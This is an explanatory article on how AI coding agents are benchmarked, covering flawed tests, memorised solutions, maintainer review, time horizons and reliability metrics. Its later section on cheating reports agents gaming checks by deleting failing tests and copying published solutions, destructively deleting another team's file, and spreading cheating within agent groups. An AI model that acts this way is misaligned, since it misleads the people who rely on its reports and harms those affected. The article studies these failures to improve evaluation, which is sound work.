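An agent that solved every other task but could not guess what the faulty tests required would score about 84%, so a model at 80.9% had almost no room to improve. The research group Epoch AI earlier estimated that 5–10% of tasks were flawed. It now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*.

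Some models passed the faulty tests because their training data included the answers. The 12 projects' code, fixes and release notes are all public. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them required a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue didn't clearly specify. The model's written reasoning referred to a later version of Django that had introduced this parameter, and the model added it to its solution.

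OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. Separate models judged the answers and checked that GPT-5 had not given the solution away. All three models could reproduce details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash recited the description and fix for one Django task when given only the task's ID number, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word. This shows that the models had been trained on some of the solutions, but OpenAI does not estimate how much this raised their scores. The audit is still persuasive, partly because OpenAI was criticising a benchmark it had built.

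### SWE-Bench Pro had similar faults

OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement. Its tasks are longer and, like the earlier ones, come from the history of real projects. On the 731 public tasks, the best score rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited this benchmark too and retracted its recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and 200 were found to be broken. Five engineers who looked at each flagged task found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The reviewers found tests that were too strict, tests so thin that incomplete solutions could pass, and descriptions that were misleading or left out requirements. The engineers considered thin tests the most common problem,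 affecting 9.4% of all tasks.

If every broken task were impossible, no model could score above 70%. The best model scored 80.3%, so it must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks. Thin tests explain some of those passes, memorized solutions may explain others, and some models looked up the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis had already removed SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings after finding that models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories. Because some faults lower scores and others raise them, an 80% score might be close to accurate, but nobody can tell from the score alone.

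According to both audits, most of the faults arise because developers write tests to check one particular change, often after a long discussion with colleagues, while an agent gets only the issue. Writing new tasks from scratch avoids this problem but costs far more.

### What maintainers think of patches that pass

Even a fair test checks only what the code does. METR (2026) asked four active maintainers of three SWE-bench Verified projects to review 296 patches by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The benchmark's tests had passed 265 of the patches. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each patch or request changes, without knowing who had written it.

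They also reviewed 47 of the original human patches, all of which the projects had merged years earlier, and accepted only 68% of them. METR used this as the standard for the models. If maintainers would merge patches for 34% of the tasks a model attempted, its adjusted score is

34% ÷ 68% = 50%.

After this adjustment, the models still scored 24 points lower on average with maintainers than on the automatic tests. Maintainers would not have merged roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. Some of these patches had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, but some broke other code or failed to fix the issue.

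The 68% is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patch reviews. The usual 95% margin is about 13 points either way, so the right figure for the model in the example could be anywhere from 42% to 62%. METR's published margins don't include this uncertainty. A gap would probably remain, since it appeared in all three projects, but its size is less certain than the 24-point figure suggests.

The conditions also differed from ordinary work because each agent had a single attempt, while a human contributor usually revises a pull request after comments. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the problems. But it also made the agents' job easier by telling the maintainers not to demand new tests with each patch. METR found weak signs that maintainers' approval rates were rising about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but most of that difference disappeared when it looked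 only at the leading model of each period. Newer models may do better on both measures.

METR suggests that the gap makes it less surprising that experienced developers in its early 2025 trial worked more slowly with AI, even though the best models at the time could solve 40–52% of SWE-bench Verified. A patch that passes the tests but needs an hour of cleanup can easily take a maintainer more time than it saves.

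### FrontierCode grades whether a change is fit to merge

Cognition, which makes the agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainers' standard. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, published in June. More than 20 maintainers of well-known open-source projects wrote its 150 tasks, spending over 40 hours on each. The instructions are about a third as long as those in SWE-Bench Pro, and the agent has to work out the rest from the project, as a human contributor would.

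The maintainers also wrote the grading criteria. Some cover "blockers", faults that would stop them from merging the change. Ordinary tests check whether the code works. Other checks limit how many files the agent may touch, or confirm that the agent's own tests fail on the old, broken code, since tests that pass there don't test the fix. A language model judges style and readability. When a correct solution uses different names from the maintainer's, another model adapts the tests to match, which avoids the `get_annotation` problem.

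In one task, the agent has to send every warning in a program through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 sent the first line of a long warning through the function and printed the other lines directly. The user sees the same text, but if a developer later changes the function to write warnings to a file, only the first line will end up there. The maintainer had made this requirement a blocker, so the solution scored zero, though it would have passed an ordinary test of the program's output. Opus 4.8 scored 34% on the hundred hardest tasks and 13% on the hardest fifty, compared with 69% on SWE-Bench Pro.

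Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) presents a harder version of the benchmark from October, with larger changes, more projects and 43% more blockers. It gives more weight to thoroughness, such as fixing a bug everywhere it occurs when the instructions mention only one place. Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest score at launch, 45.5%. Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 when it announced that model in November.

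A score of 49.1% does not mean that maintainers would merge 49.1% of the changes. A solution with any blocker scores zero, and the others earn points for the criteria they meet, including minor ones. Suppose 65% of an agent's solutions have no blockers and these earn 75% of the points on average. The score is then

0.65 × 75% ≈ 49%,

although nearly two-thirds of the changes are fit to merge. The share of acceptable changes can be higher than the score but never lower.

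The criteria also make acceptance look more settled than it is. METR's maintainers rejected almost a third of the human patches that their own projects had once merged, so a different maintainer might well have accepted the warning that scored zero. Outsiders cannot inspect the tasks, because Cognition keeps them private to stop models from training on them. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* labels that version "Not enough info". Still, the scores of Cognition's own model, SWE-2, show that the benchmark doesn't favor the company. The table combines these scores with results from Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026). Terminal-Bench consists of tasks that agents carry out from a command line.

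| Benchmark | SWE-2 | GPT-6 Astra | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 92.8% | 89.9% | +2.9 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 73.0% | 74.1% | −1.1 |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 50.0% | 53.3% | −3.3 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 23.9% | 42.8% | −18.9 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 27.3% | 57.9% | −30.6 |

The two models score about the same on the first three benchmarks, but Astra is far ahead on the last two. Terminal-Bench 2.1 is so easy for current models that it leaves little room for a difference. FrontierCode 1.1 isn't too easy, since both models missed about half the points. Developers sometimes tune a model to a benchmark they use often, but that seems unlikely to be the explanation here, because Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition built SWE-2, fell by just as much between the two versions of FrontierCode. Perhaps the older tasks needed less of some skill that Astra has and the others lack. Whatever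 the cause, a small difference on one benchmark is a poor guide to the difference on harder work.

### Time horizons

Percentage scores from different benchmarks can't be compared directly, and each benchmark stops being useful once models solve most of it. METR's time horizon instead measures ability by how long tasks take people. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours should succeed half the time on tasks that take a skilled person two hours. The time horizon measures the difficulty of the tasks, not how long an agent can work unattended, and agents usually finish the tasks much faster than people do.

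METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes one hour and another takes four, the task counts as √(1 × 4) = 2 hours. METR uses estimates for some tasks because it has no reliable human times for them. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

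METR fits a curve to the results, in which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. In terms of odds, the curve is

odds = (H ÷ t)^b,

where t is the human time, H is the 50% horizon and b controls how steeply success falls. At t = H the odds are 1, which is a 50% chance. An 80% chance means odds of 4. Claude Opus 4.6 has a 50% horizon of 12 hours and an 80% horizon of 70 minutes, so (720 ÷ 70)^b = 4, which makes b about 0.6. Each doubling of task length then cuts the odds by a third. The model should solve about 70% of three-hour tasks and 40% of 24-hour ones.

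On the same curve, a 99% chance of success would require tasks of about 20 seconds, though that number shouldn't be taken literally. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, and a single faulty task could change the result. For anyone who wants to leave an agent to work unsupervised, the 80% horizon is more relevant than the 50% one. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both from METR's data, with 95% intervals.

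| Model | Released | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |

Between the two Claude models, the 50% horizon grew 2.4-fold and the 80% horizon only 1.4-fold, but the intervals are too wide to conclude much from this. Cotra, who works at METR, explains in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that the task set has few very long tasks and that METR often had to guess how long those would take humans. METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

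In November, METR published an update with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Citing coverage in The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. At that pace it grows about tenfold in a year. In January, Cotra had given only about a one-in-five chance that the horizon would pass 40 hours by the end of 2026.

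The growth rate of METR's time horizons is more reliable than the horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But counting the people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28–47%, and a consistent error as large as the usual difference between two people's times would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3. An error that affects every model equally makes all the horizons too long or too short by the same factor, so it doesn't change their growth rate.

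Equal growth in the time horizon may not mean equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, dropped the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Across 228 tasks and 26 AIs, two-minute tasks were almost as hard for AI as 30-minute tasks. Going from a three-minute horizon to 30 minutes was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

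### Tidy tasks and messy work

The main objection to time horizons is that METR's tasks are tidier than real work. Each one is self-contained, has clear instructions and produces a result that a program can check. METR agrees with much of this objection. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of running tests.

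METR measures a task's length by how long it takes people who are new to the code. A developer who has run an online shop's payment system for five years might fix a refund bug in 20 minutes, while a contractor might need two hours because they first have to find the right file and learn how the banks respond. METR would count this as a two-hour task. If a model with a two-hour horizon fixes the bug, it saves the contractor two hours but the shop's own developer at most 20 minutes, minus the time spent checking the fix. METR says an eight-hour horizon doesn't mean that an AI can do a day of an experienced employee's job.

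In its November update, METR tried to measure some of the untidy work. In one task, models had to design new tests of AI ability, and METR's staff found none of the tests useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Neither task is ordinary programming, but the results support the objection because the same models finish week-long tasks when a program can check the answer.

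Horizons can still be meaningful. If messy work is harder by some constant factor, agents will reach any given level on it later but improve at the same rate. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, with very different starting points. But nobody has shown that the factor is constant for the parts of a developer's job that have no test.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

*Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, by Yining Hua of Harvard, tests what benchmark scores predict by examining how people's work changed when they lost access to a higher-scoring model. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Three days later, a US export control directive forced it to suspend access for all customers. Access returned on 1 July, and the paper treats the 19 days without the model as a natural experiment.

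Most Fable 5 users switched to Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic had reported SWE-Bench Pro scores of 80.0% for Fable 5 and 69.2% for Opus 4.8. Hua followed 297 developers who had used Fable 5 in its first three days and compared them with 8,908 who used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. Hua identified which model developers used from the model name that Claude Code can add to a pull request. The main outcome was the merge rate, the share of pull requests merged within seven days.

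Hua used difference-in-differences, adjusting for developer and calendar day. The estimate compares the periods before and after the suspension, when Fable 5 was available, with the suspension itself. The merge rate was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (95% interval −1.4 to +4.3), a difference that is not statistically significant.

The second part of the study covers five ordinary upgrades from one Claude model to the next in 2026. Hua compared the pull requests of 1,208 developers in the week before each upgrade with those in the week after they switched. Where both models had SWE-Bench Pro scores, the new model scored at least 5 points higher. The merge rate changed by −0.9 percentage points on average (−1.9 to +0.2), and all five estimates were slightly negative. Developers who switched merged 2.4% more pull requests per week than those who didn't, but the interval runs from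 −4.9% to +10.2%.

The design is clever because the government, not the developers, decided who lost the model and when. Comparisons can mislead when developers choose their own models. When Hua pooled pull requests from seven days in July and August, Opus 4.8 seemed to outperform Fable 5 by 2.6 points. Among pull requests by the same developer in the same project, the difference shrank to 0.9 points and was no longer significant, so most of the apparent lead came from differences in who chose each model.

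### Why the merge rate could hardly move

The result is still only weak evidence that better models make no difference. Before Fable 5 came out, the people who later used it already merged 92.7% of their pull requests within a week, so even a perfect model could have raised that rate by only 7.3 points.

Developers also used Fable 5 for only some of their work. It appeared in 82% of the group's pull requests in the first three days, 1% during the suspension and 27% afterwards. On average, use in the two periods with access was about 54 percentage points higher than during the suspension. Dividing the estimate by this difference gives an effect of about +2.7 points for pull requests that used Fable 5, with an interval from −2.6 to +8.0. An increase of 7.3 points would mean that every pull request was merged, so the suspension data are compatible with anything from slight harm to the largest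 possible benefit.

The intervals for the upgrades are narrower, but merge rates again had little room to rise. In the week before each upgrade, developers who were about to switch merged 94.5% of their pull requests, and 84% of them merged every one. A merge was also weak evidence of quality, since authors had merged 95% of the sampled pull requests themselves, usually without anybody else's approval. A better model could write clearer code or finish in half the time without changing the merge rate.

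Hua recognises the problem and looked at outcomes with more room to change. About 75% of pull requests were merged within an hour, and that share didn't change. Among pull requests that ran automatic checks, 19% failed at least one, and that share changed by only +0.3 points (−1.4 to +2.0) after the upgrades. This is better evidence than the merge rate, because a model that makes fewer mistakes should fail fewer checks. But it could fail just as many if developers gave it harder work. Hua found no sign of harder work in the titles and descriptions of the pull requests, though these are a crude guide to difficulty. A week is also a short time for developers to become more ambitious.

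The sample is also unusual. Only about 1% of merged Claude Code pull requests name the model in their description, and only 84 of the Fable 5 users opened a pull request that credited Claude during the suspension. When Hua included all their pull requests and gave each developer equal weight, access to Fable 5 raised the merge rate by 3.6 points (+0.1 to +7.1). With many checks, one significant result may be due to chance, but this one suggests that the typical developer gained more than the few who open dozens of pull requests and dominate the main estimate.

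Hua's explanation is that developers mostly delegate work the older model could already do, which is plausible and fits the high merge rates. If so, a higher score would make little difference to routine tasks but might matter a great deal for tasks that nobody delegates yet. The merge rate can't be used to test this, because it leaves out those tasks and doesn't measure the hours spent on the others. In METR's pilot with a fixed research task, people with Fable 5 were about 1.8 times as fast as people with the older Opus 4.6, but on GitHub the fast and slow results would each have counted as one merged pull request.

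## How to measure an agent's reliability

A benchmark score is an average, and agents with the same average can behave very differently. Suppose two coding agents both score 80%. The first solves the same 80% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest. The second can solve any of the tasks but fails one in five attempts at each. A team can learn which work not to give the first agent, but it can't predict which of the second agent's attempts will fail.

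### pass@k, pass^k and outcome consistency

Running each task several times separates the two agents. pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. If p is the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and the attempts are independent,

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

pass^k = p^k.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) adds a measure called outcome consistency, the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the agent's success rate on a task. A task scores 1 if the agent always or never solves it, and 0 if the agent solves it half the time.

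| Measure | Same 80% of tasks every time | Every task 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 80% | 80% |
| pass@8 | 80% | over 99.99% |
| pass^8 | 80% | 17% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.36 |

Each of these figures is an average of results calculated separately for each task. Raising the overall score of 80% to the eighth power would give 17% for both agents, which is far too low for the first agent. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn against this shortcut in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*.

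pass@k is the more useful measure when a good check exists and attempts are cheap. If the online shop has thorough tests for its invoices, an agent can try the due-date fix three times and the developer can keep whichever version passes. pass^k matters more when nobody checks the result, as when an agent issues refunds by itself.

Average success and pass@20 can also change separately. Milletarì and Kundu compared a small open model before and after extra training on about 500 business tasks. The training raised average success by 4 to 15 percentage points, depending on the type of business, but pass@20 hardly changed. This suggests that the model mainly got better at tasks it could already solve occasionally.

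### Estimating pass^k from a few runs

Nobody knows p exactly, so researchers estimate these measures from n runs of a task, of which c succeed. The usual estimators are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The second formula gives the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain only successes.

If an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs, only one of the 45 possible sets of eight runs contains no failures. The estimated pass^8, the chance that eight runs all succeed, is 1 ÷ 45, or 2.2%. A simpler method raises the observed success rate to the eighth power, which gives 0.8^8, or 17%.

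The simpler method overestimates pass^2 on average. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving a task, so its true pass^2 is 25%. In two runs, it succeeds twice 25% of the time, once 50% of the time and never 25% of the time. The simpler method squares the observed success rate, giving estimates of 100%, 25% and 0%. Weighted by how often each result occurs, these average 37.5%. The usual estimator gives 100%, 0% and 0%, for a weighted average of 25%, which is the true value.

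An estimator that is right on average can still be far off in any one test. With ten runs, the usual formula for pass^8 can only produce 0%, 2.2%, 20% or 100%. For an agent that succeeds 80% of the time, it produces 0% in about a third of tests and 100% in about a ninth. *AgentWorld* (Agarwal, Das and colleagues, 2026) interprets the 2.2% as the chance that eight users in a row have a good experience. Ten runs are too few to support such a precise statement, because eight successes in ten, the result that gives 2.2%, are compatible with a true success rate from 44% to 97%, and so with a pass^8 from 0.2% to 82%.

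The same paper's results for a customer-support agent show how much one run can change the measure. The agent ran each task 16 times with each type of simulated customer. On one task, checking whether a customer could have a refund, its success rate was 88–94% and its pass^8 was 23–50%. Those ranges correspond to 14 and 15 successes out of 16, so one extra success raised pass^8 from 23% to 50%. It is safer to choose a k much smaller than the number of runs and to publish the raw counts as well.

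### How many runs and how many tasks

An agent that completes every test run without failing may still be unreliable. If an agent fails a fraction f of the time, the chance of n runs without a failure is (1 − f)^n. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for f gives the highest failure rate consistent with n clean runs at 95% confidence.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be as high as |
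|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If an agent completes n runs without failing, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is close to 3 ÷ n, provided n is more than about 30. Showing a failure rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 runs if none fail, or about 470 if one does. In a blog post about their research, Rabanser and colleagues suggest that unsupervised agents in high-stakes work need to succeed between 99.9% and 99.999% of the time before unpredictable failures stop mattering. A team would need 3,000 runs without a failure to show the lower success rate and about 300,000 to show the higher one.

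Repeating a few tasks many times is also no substitute for testing more tasks. Milletarì and Kundu split the uncertainty of an average score into two parts. With M tasks and N runs of each,

variance = (V + W ÷ N) ÷ M,

where V measures how much the success rate differs from task to task, and W how much results vary between runs of the same task. More runs shrink only the second part.

Suppose success rates are spread evenly between 0% and 100%, so V is one-twelfth and W is one-sixth. The typical error of the average score is then as follows.

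| Tasks | Runs of each | Total runs | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.6 points |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 25 | 500 | 6.7 points |
| 100 | 5 | 500 | 3.4 points |

In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu found that treating all 400 runs as separate tasks made the error look about three times smaller than it was. One run per task gives the most precise average for a fixed number of runs, but cannot show whether the agent would succeed again on the same task. A few runs of as many tasks as possible is a reasonable compromise, but more runs will not help if the tasks are unlike the agent's real work.

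### Four parts of reliability

An agent that gives the same result every time may still fail when someone rewords the request, or give no sign that its answer is wrong. Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University therefore divide reliability into four dimensions, which they took from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, and measure them with twelve metrics.

| Dimension | Question | Metrics |
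|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcomes; types of action; order of actions; time and money used |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy with faulty tools, changed data formats or reworded instructions, each divided by normal accuracy |
| Predictability | Does its confidence show when it is right? | Calibration; discrimination; Brier score |
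| Safety | How often and how badly does it break rules? | Share of tasks without a violation; severity of the violations |

Calibration is how closely an agent's stated confidence matches its actual success rate, and discrimination is how reliably it gives successes higher confidence than failures. For example, two agents might each get eight of ten pull requests right. The first gives 80% confidence every time, so it is well calibrated but doesn't distinguish the good pull requests from the bad. The second gives 95% for the eight good ones and 30% for the two bad ones, so it discriminates perfectly but is less well calibrated.

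The first agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help a reviewer find the two faults. The second is less well calibrated, with an average gap of 10 points, but a reviewer who checks only the two pull requests with the lowest confidence will find both faults. The Brier score reflects both calibration and how well confidence separates successes from failures. It is 1 minus the average squared difference between confidence and result, with success counting as 1 and failure as 0. The first agent scores 0.84 and the second 0.98.

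The safety score is 1 minus the product of the share of tasks with a violation and the average severity of those violations. An agent that breaks a minor rule (severity 0.25) on 10% of tasks scores 0.975. One that does something disastrous (severity 1) on 1% of tasks scores 0.99, although most companies would much rather have the first agent. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of their overall score because averages hide rare disasters.

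### What the Princeton tests found

The final version of the study, from the summer of 2026, covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. The agents attempted two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 questions that require web searches, files and code. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the study used 26 airline tasks after dropping 24 with known errors.

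Each agent ran every task five times. It also received five casual rewordings of each task, some with typing errors. Other tests renamed data fields and changed date formats, or injected faults such as timeouts into the agent's tool calls. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100. The language model GPT-4o then searched the transcripts for places where the agent broke rules.

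**Consistency** of outcomes was low for every model, including the newest. Agents usually chose similar types of action from run to run but took them in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a task.

An earlier version of the paper gave the wrong formula for outcome consistency, which the researchers corrected in the final version after readers noticed. The 30% to 75% range in the researchers' blog post comes from the earlier version, so it may have been calculated with the wrong formula. Even the corrected formula overstates the consistency of inconsistent agents when each task is run only five times. An agent that solves every task 80% of the time has a true score of 0.36, but would average about 0.49 over five runs.

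**Robustness** to technical faults and changed formats was close to perfect for most models. The fault test was gentle, though. The software put a fault into 20% of calls, but according to the published pseudocode it then retried the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. The agent therefore had to deal with a fault in only about

0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 2%

of calls. Rewording caused more trouble. Most leading models coped with it on τ-bench, but several did much worse on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can start a completely different search. Some of that drop may be the fault of the rewordings, since GPT-4o wrote them and could have lost a detail.

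On **predictability**, recent models, especially Claude, were better calibrated than older ones. On GAIA, however, they were no better at discrimination, which means telling their right answers from their wrong ones, and some were worse. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench, but for most models confidence was still almost no help in identifying failures.

Calibration is also unusually sensitive to bad grading. As Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains, an agent that confidently gives a correct answer looks overconfident if the answer key is wrong. Predictability scores rose for almost every agent after the researchers removed the faulty τ-bench tasks. The same problem would arise on SWE-bench Verified, where some tests reject correct solutions. An agent that fails such a test every time would look both overconfident and perfectly consistent.

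**Safety** also improved, with recent models breaking far fewer rules on τ-bench. The most common violation was a wrong charge or refund.

### Does reliability lag behind accuracy?

The final version of Rabanser and colleagues' paper covers 24 months of model releases. Over that period, accuracy rose steadily on both τ-bench and GAIA, while their overall reliability score rose moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA.

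The researchers point out that two equally accurate agents can fail in very different ways. They accept in principle the objection that reliability will follow once agents are accurate enough, because an agent that is always right is also perfectly consistent, but they note that current agents are far from perfect.

An agent's consistency can fall as it improves. Suppose an agent always solves five of ten tasks and never solves the other five. A newer model still solves the first five every time and solves the others half the time. Its accuracy rises from 50% to 75%, but its outcome consistency falls from 1 to 0.5. The user has lost nothing, since pass^8 stays at about 50%, but the new model is harder to predict. Part of the apparent lag in reliability may therefore come from agents beginning to solve harder tasks.

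The settings may also have made newer models look less consistent than older ones. The researchers set the temperature, which controls how random the output is, to zero for ordinary models. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, don't have this setting, so they ran with their defaults, which may have added randomness. Five of the six reasoning models in the study came out in 2025 or 2026.

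The study used only one harness for each benchmark, and neither benchmark resembles ordinary programming, where agents can catch some failures by running tests. The researchers plan to test Claude Code and Codex. For now, the evidence on coding is less direct. Milletarì and Kundu cite a study of SWE-bench Verified in which small reported improvements were no larger than the variation between runs. METR's time horizons are also far shorter at 80% success than at 50%, although they don't separate tasks a model never solves from tasks it sometimes solves.

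The overall score also depends on debatable choices. It is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, and consistency is itself the average of outcome, action and resource consistency. Outcome consistency therefore makes up only a ninth of the total, the same as consistency in the choice and order of actions. A developer who gets a correct invoice fix will rarely care whether the agent edited the code or the test first. Rabanser and colleagues suggest leaving out measures that don't suit a particular use.

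Comparing the slopes of two scores can also mislead. If accuracy rises from 40% to 70%, the agent makes half as many errors. If reliability rises from 80% to 90% over the same period, its shortfall also halves, but its line on the chart is only a third as steep. In their blog post, Rabanser and colleagues say they don't expect reliability to keep following their earlier trend in a straight line, which would make it perfect within three years. They think going from 99% to 99.9% will be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%.

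The study gives good evidence that accuracy is a poor guide to the other qualities, since calibration improved while discrimination on GAIA did not. The claim that overall reliability is improving slowly is weaker, because it depends on how the researchers built the score and nobody has yet tested it this way on coding agents.

### When an agent cheats

Repeating a task doesn't reveal whether an agent cheats. An agent that deletes the failing test on every run still gets a pass^8 of 100% and perfect outcome consistency. Researchers call exploiting a flaw in the check instead of doing the work "reward hacking".

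In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents based on 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model's score is the share of runs in which its agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, 62.8%. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic.

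These rates help a buyer judge how far to trust an agent's report that it has finished. A different set of tasks would offer more or fewer chances to cheat, so the rates do not mean that 62.8% of Gemini 3.8 Flash's successes are false. Gray Swan also defines cheating broadly. In one of its scenarios, an agent that had to free up disk space deleted a large file that another team was still using, which is a serious failure even though the agent did free the space. The tasks are private, like FrontierCode's, so outsiders cannot check them.

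A more direct measure is the share of tasks an agent solves without cheating. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) measured this for 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks. The models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating. They often cheated by finding published solutions online. Strict instructions with explicit penalties reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to.

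Measured cheating rates also depend on how hard investigators look. Kouremetis reports that the US standards agency NIST had found cheating in only 0.3% of logs from the same benchmark. The models differed, which may explain part of the gap, but NIST warns that its transcript-reading tool can miss cases. Britain's AI Security Institute likewise calls its rates lower bounds. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports that all five models in the institute's cybersecurity tests cheated. When the testers asked about it afterwards, the models described the cheating as wrong less than half the time, so asking an agent whether it cheated is a poor check.

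An agent's cheating rate can also change when it works with other agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated when they had been told that work passing the visible tests would be accepted and the shared record of their teammates' work was empty. Among agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Developers who run several agents on one project should test them together, because a low cheating rate for a single agent may not hold in a group.

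### How review lowers the reliability an agent needs

Suppose an agent submits 100 changes, ten of them faulty, and reviewers catch eight of those ten, so two get through. Without review, the agent would have to be right 98% of the time to let through as few faulty changes.

Review also makes it worthwhile to try an agent that often fails. If a task takes an hour by hand, and instructing the agent and checking its work takes 15 minutes, the expected time in minutes is

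15 + (1 − p) × 60.

Suppose a task takes a developer 60 minutes by hand and checking an agent's attempt takes 15. If the developer redoes the task whenever the agent fails, the average time is 45 minutes at a success rate of 50%, and the agent breaks even at 25%. Rabanser and colleagues think this kind of human backstop helps explain why coding assistants spread so widely despite their faults. The calculation assumes that the reviewer can recognise a bad result quickly. If checking takes 40 minutes, the agent has to succeed more than two-thirds of the time to save any time.

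Human review only protects against faults in the changes that people actually review. At the company that set out to double its output, the share of pull requests with a human review fell from 89% to 68%. If 10% of changes are faulty and reviewers catch eight faults in ten, that drop alone raises the number of faults that get through from 2.9 to 4.6 per 100 changes, even if the agent is just as reliable as before. Reviewing a pull request is also too late if the agent has already changed a live database. An agent with that kind of access needs to be as reliable as an unattended one, unless a person approves each risky command before it runs.

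With good discrimination, a team could closely review only the low-confidence changes. The Princeton results give little reason to rely on this yet.

### A test for a team's own tasks

Published scores come from other people's projects, so a team that wants to give an agent more freedom should run its own test. El Filali and Bedar (2026), in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, advise starting early with a small, imperfect set of tasks. A few developers could carry out the procedure below, which combines this advice with the methods in Princeton University's comment.

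1. **Choose about 30 finished issues** that resemble the work the agent would get. Give it the code from before each fix, without the later history, and block access to the published solution.
2. **Check the grading.** The old code should fail the tests and the human fix should pass. A colleague should confirm that the issue mentions everything the tests require.
3. **Set the rules and thresholds first.** Write down what the agent must never do, such as weaken an existing test or touch payment settings, and what result would justify less supervision.
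4. **Run each issue five times** from a fresh copy of the project, with the same model, harness and instructions. Then run it once with a colleague's rewording and once with a fault, such as a tool that times out. This makes 210 runs.
5. **Ask for a confidence rating** from 0 to 100 after each run, before the agent receives any result.
6. **Grade with tests the agent has not seen, and read the transcripts.** Read every failure, every pass in which the agent changed a test, and a random sample of the rest. El Filali and Bedar consider this reading the most important part of an evaluation. It can also reveal that a failure came from a vague issue or a broken harness.

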